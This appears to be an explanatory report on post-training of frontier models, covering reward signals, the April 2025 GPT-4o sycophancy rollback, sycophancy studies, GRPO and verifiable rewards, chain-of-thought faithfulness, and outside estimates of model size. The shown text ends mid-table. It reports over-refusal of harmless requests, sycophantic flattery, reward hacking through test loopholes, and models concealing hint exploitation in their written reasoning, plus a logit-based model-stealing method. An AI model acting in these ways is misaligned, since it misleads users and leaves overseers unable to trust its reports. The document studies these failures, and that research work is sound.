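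For safety-related supervised fine-tuning, Google's staff and models write prompts meant to provoke bad answers. When a response breaks a policy or refuses a harmless request, Google replaces it using human editing and automated recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". The wider post-training data consists of multimodal prompts with answers, human preferences and examples of tool use. Google devoted a larger share of computation to reinforcement learning than it did for Gemini 1.5, but does not give the amount.

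Google's test results show a conflict between training a model to follow content policies and training it to be helpful. The Gemini 2.0 models broke Google's content policies less often than their predecessors in text conversations, but they also refused many harmless requests. On Google's automated measure of helpfulness, Gemini 2.0 Flash did 13.2% worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google then worked to reduce these refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.8% better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its rate of policy violations was only 0.9% lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's in English text, and 1.8% higher on prompts with images. Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and considered them false alarms or minor.

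### Alibaba: methods for related models

Alibaba says it used SFT and RLHF on Qwen2.5-Max but gives no further detail. Qwen's technical report on the other Qwen2.5 models, published a month earlier, is much more specific. Qwen fine-tuned those models on more than a million examples and then trained them on preferences in two steps.

In the first step, Qwen used DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, mostly for tasks such as mathematics and programming where it could check answers. In each pair, the preferred answer had passed the checks and the other had failed. In the second step, Qwen used a reward model that scored answers on qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. The model being trained generated eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

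Qwen2.5-Max came out weeks after that report, so the same team may well have used a similar procedure. Alibaba has not confirmed this, and a much larger model could need different settings even with the same methods.

### OpenAI: a mixture of reward signals

In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI writes that post-training aligns the model "to human preferences" without describing the method, but it gives more detail about speech. To discourage the audio model from imitating the user, OpenAI used only voices it had created with actors in the example answers. It also trained the model to refuse to identify people by voice. The deployed model correctly refused in 98% of test cases, compared with 83% for an early version. It also answered 83% of the requests it should answer, such as those to identify a famous quotation, up from 70%.

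A fuller description appears in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. For ChatGPT's models, the company starts with SFT on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The total reward could take a form such as:

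$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of signal $i$. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour, but it publishes neither the full list nor the weights. It mentions a "primary reward signal" without saying what kind of model or data produces it.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launch, each with new post-training. Its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model.

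### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

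In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that the update had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

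An invented example can illustrate how harmless-looking changes add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 1 higher. The weights add up to 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. The optimal policy from the earlier formula then behaves as follows:

| Weight of the primary signal | Weight of each new signal | Net reward for flattery | Flattering answers |
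|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None added | −0.5 | Under 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 (one added) | −0.2 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 (both added) | +0.1 | 73% |

Testing either new signal alone would show that candid answers still dominated. The real update was more complicated, and OpenAI names only the user ratings as a new reward signal.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called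 "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as a reward in training the update. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered users with harmful intentions, so they were unlikely to detect excessive agreement with ordinary users.

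After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight.
- Some updates get an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model before launch.
- OpenAI announces even small updates, with an explanation of their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance.

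In its first account, the company also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities. Neither account contains evidence of how well these measures worked.

### How far OpenAI's explanation can be trusted

The programmer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second account is more credible because it includes details that embarrass the company, such as the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts.

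The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says the changes "may have played a part". It does not publish the reward weights, a measure of sycophancy before and after the update, or an experiment that separates the possible causes. Testing every combination of the three changes (user ratings, memory and fresher data) would mean training eight versions of the model and measuring sycophancy in each. OpenAI may have done something like this privately, but outsiders could not, because they had neither the training data nor the reward signals.

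The two accounts also differ on user ratings. The first describes them as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward signal introduced by this update. Both could be correct if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to select training examples, but the company does not explain the difference.

Outside commentary that relies on the same public statements cannot resolve such questions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) synthesizes publicly reported information to compare OpenAI's statements with its actions.

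Independent evidence does, however, support one part of the explanation, that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 800 participants each. Participants in the first imagined themselves in a conflict and read a model's reply, while those in the second discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. In both experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than answers that challenged them, and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. The sycophantic answers also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

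The experiments used quality ratings on a seven-point scale, not ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so they do not establish what caused the April failure. However, they make it plausible that a reward based on user approval would push a model toward a similar failure.

Versions of GPT-4o other than the withdrawn one were sycophantic too. In the final version of the study, published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One user asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder quotes the most popular human answer, which explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, and GPT-4o's, which called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

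### A controlled test of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI also reported that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on other models. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information about these students.

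The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context, then the estimated change in percentage points when the model received each student's past conversations or a short profile drawn from them.

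| Model | No context | With past conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give sycophantic answers about three times in four, up from fewer than one in three. The profile contained less information than the conversations but had a much larger effect. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Testing the profile without the instruction would help separate the two effects. Unrelated conversations also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 9 points, so some of the increase may come from having a long text before the question.

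GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave sycophantic answers 41% of the time without context, and neither the conversations nor the profiles changed this rate significantly, so the effect is not inevitable. The study covered only ten conflicts, and all participants were students at US colleges. The judge's ratings also differed from people's almost a fifth of the time, which could distort the rates.

Other tests of sycophancy measure different things. Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, uses an AI system to hold conversations with the models being tested. Across 111 scenarios, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models tested all had average sycophancy scores below about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advice study found much higher rates, but the results are compatible because many of Petri's scenarios were about other risks, such as deception, and gave little opportunity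 for flattery.

Small changes to a test can alter which model looks best. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 11 recent models changed their answers under pressure. A model's rank when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to its rank when the user only questioned the answer. Some changed answers can also be corrections, so counting changes alone does not measure sycophancy.

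Newer models are still sycophantic to varying degrees. *FIGS* (2026), which uses longer conversations, gave a score of 4, indicating severe sycophancy, to 81 of 390 conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12 of 390 with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 received that score in 31 of 386, which fell to zero with a prompt that emphasised facts.

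## Reasoning modes: what the experiments show

Researchers call the text a model writes in its reasoning mode a chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, to train models to write it, but much of the reward comes from automatic checks instead of people's preferences. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, while the other three product lines offer one in different forms.

### Rewards from automatic checks

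A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute without a human judge. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it runs the model's code against tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which a correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The program doesn't score the intermediate steps, so the model can learn any way of working that tends to produce a right answer, such as checking a result or starting again.

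A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program scores them, and each attempt's score is compared with those of the rest of its group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

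Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if its "advantage" $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model gets two out of eight attempts right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give:

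| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

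The full objective limits how far one group of attempts can change the model:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

$\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1.73, the first term stops rising at 2.08, when the attempt has become 1.2 times as likely. The last term, $\beta D_i$, penalises drift from a reference model, as in RLHF.

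An older method, PPO, uses a second network called a critic to estimate how well an attempt should do. The critic is typically as large as the model. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average score, but needs more attempts per problem, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Automatic checks can have loopholes: a program might pass its tests by printing the expected outputs without doing the calculation, and the model that wrote it would get the same reward. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them, but its announcement does not explain how it achieved the reduction.

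Google confirms the general approach for its own models. *Gemini 2.5* describes a focus on verifiable rewards and model-generated scores, with training tasks that included multi-step actions and tool use. Its account of this training does not name the algorithm, so there is no basis for saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained with GRPO.

### How Qwen trained Qwen3 to reason

The technical report on Qwen3 describes the whole process for a family of open-weight models. Qwen put the largest of them through four stages.

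The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Qwen collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science that had known answers or tests. It used an older model to remove problems that were hard to check or that the older model could answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, or whose reasoning did not match the final summary. It kept this stage short so that the model would learn the basic patterns of reasoning and still have room to improve in the next stage.

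In the second stage, Qwen used GRPO on just 3,995 problems, chosen to be new to the model, varied, and as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, the equivalent of 4.5 more questions. So the model could already solve most of the questions before this stage.

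The third stage fine-tuned the model on examples of quick answers and of reasoning, so that one model could produce either. The quick examples include a reasoning section but leave it empty. Users can switch modes with a short flag in the prompt.

This stage also made a thinking budget possible. When the reasoning reaches a set length, the software stops it and inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and the model must answer now. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. Qwen had not trained it to do this, but found that it could after learning both modes.

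The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Rewards came from fixed rules, from a model that compared the answer with a reference, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. Because of this last source, a reasoning model can still pick up the faults of preference training.

Qwen trained most of the smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the larger ones instead of using the four-stage process. It found that distillation gave better results and took a tenth of the GPU hours.

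Qwen tested the finished Qwen3-235B-A22B in both modes, so the scores show how much the extra text helps when the weights stay the same:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 35.3% | 70.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.9% | 71.1% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.2% | 92.7% |
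| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2% | 83.4% |

Reasoning made by far the largest difference in mathematics and programming, where answers take many steps and developers can most easily check them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Qwen used different sampling settings in the two modes and a less restrictive prompt when testing the reasoning mode on LiveCodeBench.

### Reasoning in the four product lines

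OpenAI sold its reasoning models separately from GPT-4o, under the names o1, o3 and o4-mini. A user can ask GPT-4o to work step by step, and the steps then appear in its ordinary answer. With the reasoning models, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the original text.

Claude Sonnet 4 offers both modes in one model. In extended thinking, it can also alternate between reasoning and using tools such as web search, a feature Anthropic launched in beta. Users normally see the full reasoning, but a smaller model condenses the longest reasoning, which Anthropic said was necessary about 5% of the time. Customers who wanted the full text every time had to contact Anthropic's sales team about a "Developer Mode".

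Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically adjusts how long it reasons, and customers can set a budget in tokens. Google announced the budget option for Pro in a May 2025 blog post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*. The same post introduced "thought summaries", which give developers an edited version of the raw reasoning, organised under headings, with key details and actions such as tool use. Google was also testing a mode called Deep Think, in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers.

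Alibaba released reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max under separate names, QwQ-Max-Preview and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen3 report describes neither, but it is reasonable to guess that their training resembled that of the open-weight Qwen3 models.

Alibaba has also alternated between offering reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one model and in two. It released Qwen3 with both modes combined, then about three months later updated it as two variants, Instruct and Thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the smallest of the new Thinking models has no switch for turning reasoning off. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max can again answer with or without reasoning.

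### What a larger thinking budget does

Each reasoning token requires another pass through the network. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the thinking stage can take up to tens of thousands of passes. At Claude Sonnet 4's output price, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 30 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for a 1,000-token answer.

Google tested how this computation affects accuracy by varying the budget on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond. *Gemini 2.5* presents the results as charts and describes them as "significantly higher accuracy" with larger budgets. This is credible, given how much the two modes of Qwen3 differ, but Google chose three tests on which reasoning is particularly useful, so the gain on everyday requests could be much smaller.

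A token budget also complicates comparisons between models, because a model that writes briefly can beat a better one simply by finishing in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured this effect by comparing 20 published models with the reasoning models from which their developers had trained them. On problems where the further training had helped within a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%, so they could already solve most of these problems but had run out of tokens under the lower limit.

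### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning clearly raises the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. Yue and colleagues asked whether it also lets the model solve problems that were previously out of reach. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

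An invented example with two problems shows how one attempt and many attempts can favour different models:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer solves problem B, which the original model would almost certainly solve at least once in 256 attempts.

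Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

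The original models also assigned a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new ways to reason. But a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's solutions, did better than its original at every number of attempts.

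One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, especially in hundreds of attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts.

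They also showed why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and that the model reasons correctly in 20% of attempts. In a large group, GRPO gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of 0.97 and the others −0.24. Faulty reasoning is still rewarded when it reaches the correct answer, but on average training favors correct reasoning.

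However, lucky guesses may not explain Yue and colleagues' results. They read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the original model rarely solved and, for 24 of them, found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They checked that model's reliability by hand, but it could still make systematic errors across thousands of solutions.

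Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When they trained a model on the same problems for 20 rounds, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between rounds 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

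Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult tests. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but Chen's set-up scores a wrong answer as −1, so training can make failed attempts less likely even when none has succeeded. The overall decline therefore comes partly from how developers run the training, and it can hide new abilities.

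Yang divides the trained models' improvement on a single attempt into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the tokens run out, "reliability" is being right more often after finishing, and "reach" is solving problems that the original model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse. For the 16 models whose originals rarely ran out of tokens, reliability added 3.2 percentage points on physics problems and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang tried them again or read the solutions.

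Eight attempts are too few to prove that a model cannot solve a problem. This would overstate reach, so it does not undermine the finding that reach was small. The main physics set included only problems that another model could sometimes solve, which might have hidden some gains, but Yang also checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems.

Other researchers remain divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn to combine simple steps into solutions the original model could not produce. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the outcome probably depends on how close the original model is to solving the task.

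For published methods and models of up to about 32 billion parameters, greater reliability explains most of the gain. This does not establish a limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro or the reasoning mode of Claude Sonnet 4, because their developers can train for longer and on tasks in which the model acts, receives the result and tries again. Yue and colleagues name both approaches as possible ways to go beyond the original model's abilities.

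### Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A chain of thought is "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. Training with verifiable rewards does not directly encourage faithfulness, because the reward depends only on the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested faithfulness by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. One hint stated that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. For cases in which the model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4, mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

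Some hints implied wrongdoing, for example by telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving it the answer. Claude mentioned these hints in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting its reasoning to become more faithful as the model needed it more. Faithfulness at first rose from its starting level by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

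In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. In many cases they argued instead that the wrong answer was right. Someone who relied on the reasoning to check whether a model was exploiting a faulty reward would usually have missed it.

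Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were artificial. The questions were also easy enough that the models may not have needed their written reasoning. On a harder problem, a model may have to write down the steps it depends on, which would make important omissions less likely. The percentages also depend on the judge, since two careful judges could classify a text differently if it mentions a hint, argues against it and still ends with the hinted answer.

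Later results vary widely with the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It also summarises a study that found R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking much more faithful than models without a reasoning mode, though that study tested only hints in which the user suggested an answer.

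Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

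Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the reasoning text by editing that text. They cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and then let the model answer. If a serious mistake in one step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not rely on that step. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that used this method on Claude models. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning cannot run this test on the original text.

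### How to read a model's visible reasoning

If a model's reasoning mentions a hint or a plan to get around a test, that is good evidence that the information played a part, and a reason to investigate. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it played no part. Suppose a hidden cue determines 100 of 200 answers, and the model mentions it in 25 of those 100 and in none of the others. Of the 175 answers that do not mention the cue, 75 still depend on it, so the lack of a mention lowers the probability that the cue determined an answer only from 50% to 43%.

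Readers can check a mathematical argument or a program whether or not it describes how the model found the answer. But for a claim about motives, such as that the model ignored a user's opinion, the reasoning text gives them only the model's own account.

Summaries add a further uncertainty for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for the longest reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4, because the reader cannot tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the original text. Researchers comparing the faithfulness of different models therefore need the full text from each, or they may measure the quality of the summaries instead.

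## What outsiders have inferred from interfaces, prices and speed

Customers of a closed model can see its answers, price and speed, and sometimes the developer also publishes its tokenizer. Researchers have used each of these to estimate undisclosed details, usually the model's size. Alibaba's "over 1 trillion" for Qwen3-Max is the only parameter count a developer has disclosed for the models covered here, so it is the only direct check on these estimates.

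### Output probabilities

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary, $z = Wh$. The length of $h$ is the model's width, which is normally much smaller than the vocabulary.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 3 shows how the scores can reveal the width. Suppose the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A vector $(a, b)$ then produces the scores $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so the third score is always the sum of the other two. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can find this pattern without seeing $W$ and conclude that the width is 2. In a real model, the number of independent directions among the outputs also stops growing when it reaches the width.

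In early 2024, some companies' APIs returned enough information about output probabilities for outsiders to work out a model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all the results were exact but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same principle to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

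OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make such measurements harder or more expensive. Both papers came out before GPT-4o, the oldest model in this report, so neither tested any of the four.

This is by far the most accurate of the outside methods, but width is a poor guide to total size. The open-weight models LLaMA 65B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B both have a width of 8,192, although the second has about 37 times as many parameters. A developer could also disguise the width by adding random noise in extra dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did to make GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide.

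### Tokenizers

OpenAI has published GPT-4o's text tokenizer, which carries traces of the text used to build it. In byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building tokenizers, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text and merges them into a new token. It then counts again and repeats the process many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in the order they were made.

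Suppose the text is a mixture of English and German, with these invented frequencies:

| Pair | Share of pairs in English | Share of pairs in German |
|---|---|---|
| th | 3% | 0% |
| en | 1% | 4% |
| in | 2% | 1% |

Let $a$ be the English share of the text. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "en", then "th" was more frequent in the mixture:

$$3a > a + 4(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 0.67$$

If it merged "en" before "in", then:

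$$a + 4(1-a) > 2a + (1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a < 0.75$$

Two merges are enough to place the English share between 67% and 75%. A real tokenizer has far more merges, but its training data also has many more languages to separate.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) introduced this approach and tested it on tokenizers built from known mixtures, recovering the proportions with high precision. It estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, a much larger share than for its predecessors. It also estimates that about 60% of the text used to train a Claude tokenizer was code, but that result predates Claude Sonnet 4 by almost a year and may not apply to it.

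The 39% estimate applies to the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer, which may have a different mix from the model's training data. A developer usually builds the tokenizer first, from a sample, and may include extra text in smaller languages so that they need fewer tokens. Companies also reuse tokenizers. Meta extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer to make Llama 3's, so many of the merges in Llama 3's tokenizer reflect OpenAI's choice of text. The estimate also excludes images and sound, which do not pass through the text tokenizer.

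### Generation speed

To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's active parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic itself, so it limits the speed:

$$v \le \frac{m\,B}{b\,N_{\text{active}}}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens per second, $B$ is the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chips can read per second), $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters. The factor $m$, normally 1, is the number of tokens the model produces each time the chips read its parameters.

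A server with eight chips that can each read 4 terabytes a second can read 32 terabytes a second in total. If a model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, generating each token requires reading 0.1 terabytes, so a user gets at most 320 tokens a second. Real systems are slower, because the chips must also exchange results and read stored information about the conversation.

An outsider has to work backwards from the speed, and the answer depends heavily on the set-up. If a service delivers 100 tokens a second, the largest possible number of active parameters is:

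| Chips | Bits per parameter | Tokens per reading | Maximum active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 160 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 320 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 800 billion |
| 32 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.2 trillion |

The last two rows assume speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The system keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects. If each pass yields 2.5 tokens on average, the same speed could come from a model 2.5 times as large.

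### Price

A model's price gives some indication of its size because larger models cost more to run, but the cost per token also depends on how many people use the server at once. In batching, the chips read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for every user in the batch. At $3 per chip per hour, the server in the example costs $24 an hour. If it serves one person at 320 tokens a second, it produces 1.15 million tokens an hour, at about $21 per million. If it serves 50 people at 100 tokens a second each, it produces 18 million tokens an hour, at $1.33 per million. The price also includes the developer's profit margin, which is also unknown.

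Batching also changes what speed reveals about a mixture-of-experts model. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read many more experts than a single token needs. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. If the choices were random, the share of experts that 50 simultaneous tokens would use is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{50} \approx 96\%$$

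The speed of a busy service therefore depends on something closer to the total parameter count than to the active one.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o

The best-known estimate based on price and speed comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion total parameters and wrote that this could "easily" be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

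The argument starts from a comparison with OpenAI's earlier models:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
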